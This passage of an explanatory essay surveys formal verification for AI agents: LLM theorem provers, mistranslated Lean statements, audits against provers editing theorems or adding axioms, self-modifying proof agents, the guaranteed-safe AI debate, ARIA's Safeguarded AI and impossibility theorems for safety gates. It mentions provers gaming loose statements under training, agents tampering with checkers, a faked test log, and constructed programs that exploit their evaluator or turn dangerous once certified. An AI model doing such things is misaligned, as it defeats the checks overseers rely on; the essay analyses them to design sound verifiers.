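The larger version, with 32 billion parameters, solved 88.1% of miniF2F with up to 32 attempts per problem, and 90.4% when it could also use error messages to revise failed proofs. A version with 8 billion parameters solved 84.6% and beat a DeepSeek prover about 80 times its size.

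Davis's system uses Goedel-Prover-V2 and adds a way to break up hard theorems. When direct attempts fail, a general language model writes a sketch of the proof, with some intermediate claims left unproved. Lean checks that these claims together imply the theorem. The system then tries to prove each claim separately, splitting it further if necessary. A false claim in the sketch wastes time, but it cannot cause the system to accept a false theorem, because Lean also checks the completed proof.

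### Scores in October 2026

Newer systems have overtaken both. PutnamBench, a set of problems from a competition for North American undergraduates, shows how quickly this happened:

| Date | System | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 49 of 658 |
| August 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86, with up to 184 attempts at each |
| January 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 |
| October 2026 | EasyProver | 669 of 672 |

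The first three rows come from the lecture. The last comes from *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), which also cites a score of 100% on the public leaderboard. Their system, EasyProver, solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO.

AlphaProof needed a specially trained network, but EasyProver uses Anthropic's general-purpose model Fable 5 without any further training. A main agent starts helper agents, which try different strategies or prove intermediate results. Each helper reports what it found, so its failed attempts don't take up space in the main agent's context. The hardest proofs took more than 300 helpers. Ganguly and colleagues didn't test the same model without this setup, so we can't tell how much it contributed to the success.

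The model may also have seen informal solutions to some of the problems during training, so its results may not show how well it would do on new mathematics. This doesn't affect whether the theorems are proved, since Lean checks a remembered proof in the same way as an original one.

The suggester-verifier design should allow replacements like the change from AlphaProof to EasyProver. The new search component shares almost nothing with the old one, and nobody has to study it before accepting its proofs.

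### Proofs about program code

Proving that a program is correct is closer to what an agent needs than solving competition problems. VERINA, a set of 189 tasks, tests whether a system can prove that a short program meets its specification. In the 2025 study that introduced it, the best system solved 4.9% of the tasks in one attempt. EasyProver has since proved either the statement or its negation for all 189.

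NTP4VC contains 600 conditions from industrial verification work, similar to those a host derives from a program in proof-carrying code. An earlier study found that specialised provers solved at most 3% of them. EasyProver proved 588 and refuted nine.

Refutations show how often the tasks themselves contain mistakes. In 2025 the company Harmonic reported resolving 183 VERINA tasks, 160 of them with proofs, which leaves 23 refutations, about one in eight of the resolved tasks. In those tasks, the program did not meet its specification as written, so either the program or the specification was wrong.

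These tests had become too easy, so Ganguly and colleagues built a harder one. A language model wrote Rust solutions to programming puzzles, and a tool translated them into Lean. The researchers kept a program only if the Rust and Lean versions gave the same answers on test inputs. Another agent then wrote statements about the translated program, which the prover could not change.

Real code has complications that textbook algorithms leave out. For example, a program might average two numbers by adding them and halving the sum. If it stores numbers in 32 bits, the largest it can hold is about 4.29 billion, so adding 3 billion and 3 billion overflows. "The program always returns the average" is therefore false, although the formula is right. A correct statement has to limit the inputs, and its proof has to show that the addition never overflows within those limits.

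EasyProver had 30 minutes for each of 2,000 such statements. It proved 1,054 of them (52.7%), with success rates ranging from 66.7% on easy puzzles to 37.6% on hard ones. Almost all the rest were neither proved nor refuted. The researchers had removed statements for which a quick search found a counterexample, but some of the unresolved ones may still be false. 52.7% therefore probably understates the share of true statements EasyProver can prove, but it is still far below the near-perfect scores on the older tests.

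Many of these programs contain loops. Necula and Lee had to find loop invariants by hand, but language models can now do some of that work.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a collection of new results from an unreleased model. The collection contains 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science.

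Many of the results come with Lean proofs, and Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI will add more. The others rely on ordinary written arguments, which OpenAI says may contain errors. As of 7 October, mathematicians had not independently confirmed the main claims, and the group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed them.

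Anyone can run Lean on the formal proofs without understanding the arguments, which is a big advantage when hundreds of papers appear on one day. But someone still has to read each formal statement, and every definition it uses, to check whether it matches the manuscript's claim. For a problem at the edge of research, this takes an expert.

A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it. In August, OpenAI had published a smaller collection, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

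### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The lecture gives a simple example of a mistranslation. The intended theorem is that every prime number greater than 2 is odd, but the Lean version assumes that p is prime and that p = 4, and concludes that p is odd. Lean accepts a proof because no number satisfies both assumptions, and contradictory assumptions imply any conclusion, including that p is 100.

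Other mistakes come from Lean's conventions. Lean defines division by zero to give 0, so users don't have to prove at every step that they aren't dividing by zero. As a result, "there is a number x with 1/x = 0" is a theorem in Lean, with x = 0 as the example, although no such number exists in ordinary mathematics.

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect some of these errors automatically. If a problem has just one answer but Lean accepts proofs of two, the translation must be wrong. For example, one problem asks how many children can share 12 candies if each child gets 4. The answer is 3, but the translation only required a number that divides 12, so Lean also accepted a proof that the answer is 6.

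The researchers tested this on 626 competition problems. They found such errors in 1.8% of the translations by GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model at the time, and in at least 6.1% of those by three smaller open models. The true error rates are probably higher, because the method detects an error only if the provers prove two different answers. In the main test of the open models, the provers found a proof for only 46% of the statements. They proved two conflicting answers for 5.4%, or about 12% of the statements they could prove. The method also misses a mistranslation that has only one provable answer, even if that answer is wrong.

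Another language model can review the translations, but it can miss errors. Lin and colleagues gave the 225 statements they had caught to two strong models. Both models labeled 187 of them wrong, but both also labeled 17 faithful. The models reversed those 17 labels only after being told that Lean had accepted two answers.

A prover can also exploit a loose statement. If the task is to find all x with x² = 4 and prove the answer correct, it can answer "the set of all x with x² = 4". Lean accepts this, although it solves nothing. If the model is also rewarded in training whenever Lean accepts a proof, it learns to keep giving such answers. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues let their prover suggest new answers only when the proposed answers are all plain numbers, and they require the new answers to be plain numbers too.

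### Making sure the prover answers the question asked

Even when the original statement is right, the prover may change it. A language-model agent that can edit files might weaken a theorem, redefine one of its terms or add the conclusion as an axiom, and the file would still compile. People and AI systems have also tried to make the checkers themselves accept false theorems, and have sometimes succeeded.

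Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ProsaBuddy*, describe an audit against such changes. Their agents use the prover Rocq to prove results about real-time systems, in which programs have to finish by strict deadlines. When an agent says it has finished, a separate process makes three checks:

1. Rocq accepts the whole file, and the proof has no unfinished steps.
2. The proof contains only commands that advance it or display information. An agent therefore cannot add an axiom there.
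3. Apart from the proof, the file matches a copy saved before the agent started. The only exception is that the agent may load two trusted libraries.

The third check catches an altered theorem or definition. But the audit examines the text of the file, not the finished proof that the kernel checks. It can therefore miss a problem caused by a bug in the compiler, a tactic, a trusted library, the program that analyses the text, or the audit script. Its trusted base includes all of these as well as the kernel, and Liu and colleagues say they have not formally verified the audit.

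EasyProver also keeps the statement fixed, but it checks axioms more directly. After compiling the file, it has Lean list every axiom the theorem depends on, including any from libraries, and compares the list with the permitted axioms. Ordinary mathematics in Lean normally uses three standard axioms, so an unexpected fourth is easy to spot.

ProsaBuddy proved 17 of 24 new results from the scheduling literature, while none of the five competing systems proved more than three. These theorems are much harder to read than competition problems. A PutnamBench problem takes at most 20 lines, but a scheduling theorem with all its definitions often takes several hundred. The audit can show that an agent did not change those lines, but people still have to check that the lines describe the intended scheduler.

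### A prover that rewrites itself

A fixed verifier lets an agent improve its suggester without proving that the new one is sound. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system along these lines in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*. Its agents can rewrite their prompts, their tools, the way they search for proofs and the code that makes these changes, but not the runtime, which checks proofs, keeps score and manages the test problems.

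A rewrite needs no proof that it is an improvement. The new code only has to run and return output in the right form. After that, the runtime takes six precautions whenever an agent claims to have solved a problem:

- It ignores the agent's own report and checks the returned proof against the original statement.
- It rejects commands that could replace the theorem with a different one.
- It counts an intermediate result as solved only if Lean has verified it.
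- It protects its own files, and reverts or rejects any tampering.
- It runs the agent's code in a separate process on a copy of the files.
- It rejects proofs with unfinished steps.

A faked test log like the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine would therefore achieve nothing here.

The first agent solved 12.7% of 244 miniF2F problems that the system never used for selection. After 15 generations of rewriting, the best agent solved 45.1%. The practice problems in this run became harder as the agents improved, while a second run with fixed practice problems reached 32.0%. That suggests that harder practice problems help, but Li and colleagues did only one run of each kind. The comparison also favours the first run, because they tested eight of its rewritten agents on the 244 problems and only two from the second run, which gave the first run more chances to score high by luck.

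Some later agents also did worse than earlier ones. A bad rewrite could make an agent less capable, but it couldn't get a false proof accepted unless it also got past the runtime or Lean. Hand-designed systems had already reached 99.2% on miniF2F, so this one isn't a strong prover, but it shows that a suggester can change nearly all of its own code while the rules for accepting a proof stay the same.

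### From theorems to actions

A suggester-verifier agent could use any of these models as its suggester and replace it when a better one appeared. It could also borrow the technique of looking for disproofs. In the earlier example with four actions, a suggester that proved C worse than the default could drop C and spend the remaining time on B.

Other features of mathematics make provers look better than an agent with the same abilities would. People write the statement of a competition problem and have time to examine it. An agent would need a new target theorem for each decision, and its definition of expected utility would have to describe the world correctly. A stronger suggester does not help with errors in that definition, and may be better at finding a proof that depends on one.

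A failed proof also does a mathematician little harm. EasyProver left almost half of its programming statements unproved after 30 minutes each, without consequence. By contrast, a car that makes a decision every half second has to start braking if its proof is late.

Finally, accepting a proof in mathematics has no direct physical effect. If one of OpenAI's manuscripts turns out to prove the wrong statement, the company can publish a corrected version and keep the old one on record. But an agent that opens a valve because of such a proof may cause a tank to overflow before anyone rereads the statement.

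## Can safe action in the physical world be stated precisely enough to prove?

People can state some safety properties precisely enough to prove, such as "this program never writes outside its folder", but nobody has yet done so for "this action causes no serious harm". A proof about a physical action is a proof about a mathematical model of the world, and a proof checker cannot check whether the model matches the world. Supporters of "guaranteed safe" AI think people can build good enough models with the help of AI. Critics think this is far out of reach for biology, human behaviour and determined attackers, which are involved in most of the risks that worry both sides.

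### A valid proof and an overdose

Suppose an agent controls a pump that gives a patient a drug, and must prove that the level in the blood stays below 10 mg per litre. In its model, the patient has 5 litres of blood, and half of any dose is gone after four hours. The patient got 30 mg four hours ago, so 15 mg should be left, which is 3 mg per litre. Another 30 mg would add 6 mg per litre and bring the level to 9. The agent proves that the level stays below the limit, and the pump gives the dose.

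The patient can still come to harm in three ways:

- The model is wrong. The patient's kidneys are failing and the whole first dose is still in the blood, so the level reaches 12.
- The property is wrong. A level of 9 is safe for most adults, but this patient takes another drug that makes it dangerous.
- The link between the formal action and the real one is wrong. The pump delivers 15 ml, which normally contains 30 mg, but somebody has attached a double-strength bag. The patient gets 60 mg, and the level reaches 15.

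The proof is valid in each case, so a second proof checker would not help. A blood test could reveal the error in the model, and a barcode reader could catch the wrong bag, but somebody who knows the patient has to notice that the limit is too high.

Checking which axioms a proof uses doesn't catch a wrong property either. Suppose someone defines a command as safe if it deletes no files. A command that overwrites every file with blanks meets this definition, and the proof needs no added axioms. Koomullil tested a gate with this kind of weakness, which required an agent working with files to show that each action met certain conditions. The proofs for whole sequences of actions used no axioms. The gate blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, and it blocked no legitimate deletions. The remaining unsafe actions got through because the conditions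 did not cover them. Someone could use the log to find which conditions to extend, but only after recognising that the actions were unsafe.

### A folder and a definition of harm

The folder property can be stated in one line: every file written during the run is really located inside the folder. To make this exact, programmers must list every operation that can write to a file and describe how the operating system finds a file's location, including through links. This is a lot of work, but they can finish it because the operating system was designed by people. They don't need to know the files' contents or the agent's goals.

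*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sketches a definition of harm that uses a causal model. The model includes a score from 0 to 1 for each outcome and a default score for what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome that scores below the default and some other action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose a treatment leads to an outcome scored 0.3, another treatment would have led to 0.7, and the default is 0.5. Under the definition, the treatment caused harm. If the default were 0.2, because most patients with this disease do worse, the same treatment would have caused none. Someone therefore has to choose the default, score every outcome and work out what each alternative would have caused. Doctors might agree on all this for one patient and one drug, but nobody knows how to do it for a message that a million people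 will read. Dalrymple and colleagues say that using the definition in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

We could replace harm with something easier to measure, such as hospital admissions, but a strong suggester might find actions that keep admissions low and still hurt people. The folder property doesn't rule out harm either, since an agent could overwrite the only copy of a patient's records without leaving its folder.

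### The optimistic case

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems in safety-critical roles to come with a guarantee built from three parts:

- The world model describes, for each state and action, what could happen next and how likely it is. Where nobody knows the odds, it can give a whole set of possible probabilities.
- The safety specification gives the system's behaviour a score between 0 and 1, such as its probability of never causing an overdose.
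- The verifier calculates this score or puts a limit on it, and supplies evidence that other people can check.

The system has to meet a fixed standard, such as at most one overdose in a million doses, whereas in the 2014 suggester-verifier model an action only has to be as good as the fallback.

They rank world models by how much safety each kind would give. A learned simulator that nobody understands is near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that experts have fully checked rank higher, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics rank higher still. A specification that holds in every possible world, and so needs no model, is at the top. The folder property comes close, because it needs a model only of the computer.

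Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence. They note that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its precautions within a day. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The bridges are good evidence that theory improves safety but weaker evidence for proof, because engineers who model a structure get estimates of how it will behave, not guarantees, as Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*.

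Dalrymple's earlier Open Agency Architecture is a related proposal for a more ambitious, larger-scale suggester-verifier agent. A superintelligent AI stays in a sealed environment and may only propose a much smaller control program, with an argument that the program meets a specification within a model of the Earth. People settle all questions about what is good beforehand, when they write the specification, with help from AI that is no smarter than they are. If the superintelligence cannot justify a strong enough bound, its program is not released.

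Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) extends the demand for proof to hardware. To stop a terrorist group from releasing a virus, for example, they propose building the AI that designs molecules, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the delivery drones so that none works without a proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues describe starting with simple components, such as sensors that erase their secret keys when tampered with, and combining them into larger systems.

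### Untrusted search for certificates

Supporters expect AI to do most of the searching. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Nora Ammann describes certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. A standard example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that shrinks as a system settles down.

Suppose x and y measure how far two settings of a machine are from their targets. Each second, the controller changes x to 0.5x + y and y to 0.5y. We want to prove that x never goes above 2 if x starts at 0 and y at 1. An obvious quantity to try is x² + y², but it rises from 1 to 1.25 in the first second. A search program might suggest x² + 4y² instead. In one second this falls by

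(0.5x − y)² + 0.5x² + y²

A sum of squares is never negative, so x² + 4y² never rises. It starts at 4, so x² never exceeds 4 and x never exceeds 2. A neural network may need millions of attempts to find such a formula, but the checker only has to multiply out the brackets.

This moves people's main job from checking proofs to checking specifications and assumptions, where Ammann expects trust to concentrate. Her programme is developing tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI look for cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For the pump, one specification might limit the drug level to 10 mg per litre at every moment, and another might limit only the hourly average to that level. An AI could find that a level of 18 for half an hour and 1 for the next half hour passes only the second, with an average of 9.5, and a doctor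 could judge that case without reading any proofs.

These tools would help, but they cannot reveal a problem that neither the people nor the AI thought to look for. An AI that chooses which cases people see also influences them in a way that no proof check covers. Ammann leaves open how much help the programme can get from AI models without knowing how reliable and well aligned they are.

### Proofs about machines in the world

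Dickson mainly objects that nobody has a proof of this kind for any physical machine. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that its design had no internal bugs. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

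Dalrymple and colleagues reply that partial successes are worth having, and that a system should watch for signs that its model is wrong and switch to a trustworthy backup. In the pump example, a blood test showing 6 mg per litre instead of the expected 3 would stop the second dose. This approach helps when an error shows up before the damage is done, but not when a virus has already escaped.

Dickson also takes supporters to be promising a failure rate of zero. That fits Tegmark and Omohundro, but Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper limit on the probability of failure. They show that if the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. With ε at 0.1%, this minimum is 99% over ten steps but only 37% over a thousand, which favours short plans and frequent new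 checks. The formula also partly supports Dickson, because ε must come from data or judgement, so the final figure is no more certain than the estimate of ε.

### Biology

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that would make a DNA sequence only after verifying that its risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson objects that predicting what a new virus will do would require simulating it in a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk critical of such proposals, says they would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

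Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model doesn't have to be complete and can include its own uncertainty. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate world model, so if such an AI is possible, good enough models are too. That doesn't quite follow, because the AI's model might be one that no human can read, and a safety proof has to cover every plan the specification allows, while an attacker needs only one plan that works.

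Some useful properties, however, need less than Dickson asks for. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, checking this property means comparing text, much like the folder property. But the property does not cover new pathogens that are missing from the list. A synthesiser could instead make only sequences already known to be harmless, but it would then refuse most of the new ones that researchers want to study.

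### People

Modelling people is hard for a different reason. Dickson asks how anyone could prove that a chatbot's answer will not mislead people. The developer doesn't know who will see the answer, and even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the model list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and that the proof cover each possibility. This works well for traffic. If a pedestrian is 6 metres from a car's path and can run at no more than 6 m/s, they need at least a second to reach it. A car that will be past in less than a second is safe whatever the pedestrian decides.

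The same method fails for conversation. If a reader might do anything after seeing a message, a reader might do something terrible after seeing "good morning", so the verifier has to reject every message. The verifier can approve a message only if the model includes assumptions about how words affect people, and nobody can state those assumptions with confidence.

Critics of the Open Agency Architecture asked how a specification could rule out an AI that drives people mad with propaganda. Dalrymple replied that his model would leave human behaviour mostly unspecified, so the search would have no detailed account of human minds to exploit. He accepted that somebody could deliberately add one, and classed that as misuse.

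### Attackers

A program can be secure against attack and still endanger other systems. To prove that an agent's harmless-looking requests never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, we would need a description of every database it might reach, bugs included. Omohundro proposes verifying the systems that attackers would target. If a database provably never leaks secrets, whatever requests it receives, nobody needs to define which requests are malicious. This seems the best of the replies because it replaces a property that nobody can state with one that programmers can state. However, it protects only the systems that somebody has rebuilt and verified.

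Dickson's last objection is that a buyer who receives a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser cannot easily tell whether it describes the machine on the bench, which might have a hidden back door or a manufacturing fault. The user of a chatbot on a distant server cannot inspect anything. Tamper-detecting hardware is meant to solve this, but Ammann still lists it among the open problems.

Dickson also predicted that AI would help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications. Language-model provers have since improved greatly, as Omohundro expected in his reply to Dickson, but models of people and diseases have not improved comparably.

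### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed for the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show AI doing valuable work in the physical world under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses.

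The plan then changed twice. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple cancelled a competition to fund a specialist machine-learning team. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, though existing projects could finish. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

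The physical work ARIA describes is mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and is now testing tools with industrial partners. Newer funding goes to software and hardware. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a post from ARIA, announced £20 million for projects that run in eight-week sprints, and ARIA has since funded eight projects with £22 million. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and the containment of AI agents. The programme is due to end in 2027.

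ARIA has moved away from physical guarantees to the area where specifications are easiest to write and where verified systems have already survived attack. It does not say that it moved because physical guarantees were too hard to specify. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, verified software held up against professional attackers on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board.

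Dalrymple's favoured demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send their commands over the internet. Its specification might be that no command gets through unless an authorised operator sent it. Programmers can state that rule completely, and enforcing it would protect a water supply from outsiders without requiring a model of the water. The firewall would not stop an authorised operator, or an agent with an operator's permissions, from sending a command that poisons the supply.

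## Does demanding proof give up the power of the search component?

An agent that demands proof rejects every good proposal that its suggester cannot prove acceptable in time. Papers from 2026 show that any automatic gate that must judge every possible program and never accept a bad one will also reject some good ones. But the theorems concern the worst case, and a suggester can avoid much of this loss by choosing designs that are easy to prove acceptable.

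### Acceptable is easier to prove than best

The suggester may use any method to find a proposal. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, it only has to prove that the proposal is at least as good as the fallback action.

Proving that a proposal improves on the current solution can be far easier than proving that it is the best one. Suppose a delivery van makes a round trip through 20 towns, which it can do by about 6 × 10^16 different routes. The suggester can prove that a new route is shorter than the present one by adding up the 20 distances in each and comparing the totals. To prove that no other route is shorter still, it would have to rule out all the rest.

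This example suits the suggester because a table of distances is enough to answer the question. If a route is better because it tires drivers less, an experienced dispatcher may be confident of that but unable to prove it.

### What the agent loses

In the earlier example with four actions, holding was worth 0.40, A 0.55, B 0.90 and C 0.20. If the suggester can prove only that A is acceptable, the agent gets 0.55 when 0.90 was available, so it achieves 30% of the possible gain over holding.

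A better suggester would recover this loss only if B has a proof short enough to find before the deadline. It can't help if the theory is too weak or the shortest proof is too long to write down.

How bad this loss is depends on the alternative. An agent that simply obeyed its suggester would get 0.90 when the suggester proposed B and 0.20 when it proposed C. If those were the only two proposals, the suggester would have to propose B more than half the time for the agent to average more than 0.55. If C were worth 0, it would have to propose B more than 61% of the time. A good record wouldn't be enough to justify obedience, because a suggester that proposed B on a hundred ordinary days might propose C on an unusual one.

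### A program that is good only if the gate rejects it

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can accept every improvement and nothing else for all programs. They use a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when started on the input 0, and 0 otherwise. The gate reads the code of the present program and of a candidate replacement, and must always stop with a verdict. It is sound if it accepts only candidates that score higher than the present program, and complete if it accepts every such candidate.

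Suppose the present program outputs 0, so it scores 0. Here is a candidate that defeats the gate:

```
candidate:
    verdict = gate(present program, candidate)
    if verdict is "accept": output 0
    if verdict is "reject": output 1
```

If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0 and is no improvement, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects it, the candidate outputs 1 and would have been an improvement, so the gate isn't complete. The candidate has to refer to its own code, which Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees is possible.

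The same construction works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this first result is close to Rice's theorem, the 1953 result that no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that exploits the gate, much as an AI system might learn to exploit its evaluator.

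### Searching, tossing coins and hiding the gate

It seems easier for a gate to find one improvement than to judge every candidate. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a search program that receives the code of a proposal generator. If any of the generator's proposals is an improvement, the program must return one that is, and it must never return anything else.

This fails too if the generator proposes a special candidate first and then endless copies of the present program, which scores 0. The special candidate runs the search program on this same generator. If the search picks the special candidate, the candidate outputs 0 and is no better than the present program. If the search picks anything else or gives up, the candidate outputs 1, so the search has missed the only improvement.

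Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always stops, and gives the wrong verdict with probability at most 1/3 on every input. For a given input it uses only finitely many coin sequences, so an ordinary program can try them all and calculate the gate's chance of accepting. For example, if the gate tosses ten coins and accepts after 700 of the 1,024 sequences, that chance is about 68%. A program that accepted whenever the chance was at least 50% would be a perfect gate without randomness, but no such gate can exist.

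Designers could also hide the gate's code. Some candidate would still defeat the gate, but an attacker who cannot see the code may be unable to construct that candidate. This protection weakens if the attacker can learn from the gate's verdicts. A gate that stores earlier candidates can also be defeated, because some candidate defeats it in each state of its memory.

The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, since a person isn't a program of the kind the proof assumes. Moser and colleagues treat this limit as a reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't show that people would recognise every improvement. A reviewer faced with the self-referential candidate would still have to work out what the gate does.

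### Time limits bring the guarantees back

Perfect gates become possible if the score counts only what a program does within a time limit. Moser and colleagues describe a gate that considers a fixed number of proposals, limits the time spent generating each one, and runs each for at most T steps. It returns the first proposal that scores higher than the current program within T steps. This gate always stops, and it returns only programs that improve the time-limited score. It finds an improvement if the proposals it considers include one and the generator produces them all in time.

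The self-referential candidate no longer works because it would have to run the gate, which takes more than T steps. The candidate runs out of time and scores 0, so the gate correctly rejects it.

But the limited score can rise while the true score falls. Suppose a program has six tasks, and its true score is the number it eventually gets right. In each round, the new version solves one more task quickly and gets one more task wrong:

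| Version | Right within the limit | Right after the limit | Wrong | Limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| First update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Second update | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third update | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates, and the program then solves half as many tasks as before. This can happen without any candidate using information about the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss in this example.

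A proof gate would block the first update if the target theorem were about the true score, since a program that solves five tasks is worse than one that solves six. If the theorem were about the limited score, the suggester could prove it for every update in the table.

### What a proof gate gives up

A proof gate with a sound theory accepts only true improvements, but it doesn't accept all of them. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate can reject everything or accept everything. Moser and colleagues show that a proof gate misses infinitely many improvements. A program could list everything such a gate might accept by going through all possible proofs. No program can list all the true improvements, because it would have to identify every present program that never outputs 1, including those that run forever. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, a programmer could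 add them to the first list and get a complete one.

For example, suppose the present program searches for an odd perfect number, an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, and outputs 1 if it finds one. Mathematicians have never found such a number or proved that none exists. The proposed replacement outputs 1 without searching. If there are no odd perfect numbers, the replacement is better, but nobody can yet prove that it is.

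A suggester-verifier agent could still accept this replacement, because it requires only a proof that the replacement is at least as good, and 1 is the highest possible score. Under this score, the weaker requirement rules out no improvements, since every improvement stops and outputs 1, and a record of its run proves that. The conclusion that a proof gate must miss infinitely many improvements therefore depends on requiring a strict improvement, at least for the score that Moser and colleagues use.

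The weaker requirement doesn't help when a good score depends on something never happening. Suppose a program scores 1 if it never opens two particular valves together, and the fallback provably never opens either one. The suggester then has to prove that its candidate will never open both together, and for some safe candidates no such proof exists.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, take any method of certifying agents as safe that is never wrong and construct a safe agent that it cannot certify. Before each action, the agent runs the method on its own code for a little longer than the last time. If the method has certified the agent, the agent does something dangerous. Otherwise, it does something harmless. If the method ever certified this agent, the agent would eventually become dangerous and the method would have been wrong.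 So the method never certifies it, and the agent does the harmless thing forever.

### Proofs that are too long

Even when a proof exists, it may be too long to use. One example is the sentence "this sentence has no proof in T with fewer than 10^100 symbols". If T is consistent and covers ordinary arithmetic, the sentence is true, because if it had a proof that short, T would prove both the sentence and its negation. The sentence is also provable in T, by checking every string of fewer than 10^100 symbols and finding that none is a proof of it. But every proof of it in T has at least 10^100 symbols, which is more than anyone could store.

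A stronger theory, with the extra axiom that T is consistent, can prove the same sentence in a few pages. So an agent that isn't allowed to adopt new axioms may have to reject some proposals only because their proofs are too long.

Short proofs can also be hard to find. NP is the class of problems in which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Is there a round trip through these towns shorter than 500 km?" is in NP, because the route is the proof. So is "does this statement have a proof of at most 1,000 symbols?", with the allowed length as part of the problem. With an alphabet of ten symbols, though, there are 10^1,000 strings of that length to search. Most computer scientists believe that no method is fast on all problems in NP, though nobody has proved this. A suggester that is good at guessing can still solve many of them.

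Safety questions about agents can be even harder. Franco and Gershenson study agents that remember a limited number of recent entries, each with a limited range of values. If a computer can recognise the dangerous actions and each tool always finishes, a verifier can determine whether such an agent is safe by running it until it stops or its memory repeats. But this can take too long. If the agent remembers ten entries, each a digit from 0 to 9, a verifier that can only observe the agent's responses may have to try 10,000,000,009 different memories before it can be sure.

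Even with the agent's code available, deciding whether the agent is safe is PSPACE-complete in general, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. If every safe agent of this kind had a short proof of safety that a computer could check quickly, every PSPACE problem would be in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that, so some of these agents probably have no such proof, whatever proof format the designers choose.

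### Choosing programs that are easy to prove

These theorems show that some good programs cannot get through the gate, but the agent may still be able to get the same behavior from programs that can. Franco and Gershenson's uncertifiable agent always does the same harmless thing, so a one-line program that does that thing is just as good and easy to prove safe. If a gate rejects Moser and colleagues' candidate, the candidate outputs 1, and so does the program "output 1". A suggester that needs approval gains nothing by proposing the complicated version.

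If the agent can check each step before taking it, it can use some suggestions that it couldn't otherwise prove safe. Suppose a controller never opens two valves that must not be open together, but nobody can prove this. The suggester can add a guard that stops the controller if a command would open both, as proof-carrying code does for doubtful memory addresses. The proof then only has to cover the guard. If the original controller was safe, the guard never interferes and the agent loses only the time for the checks.

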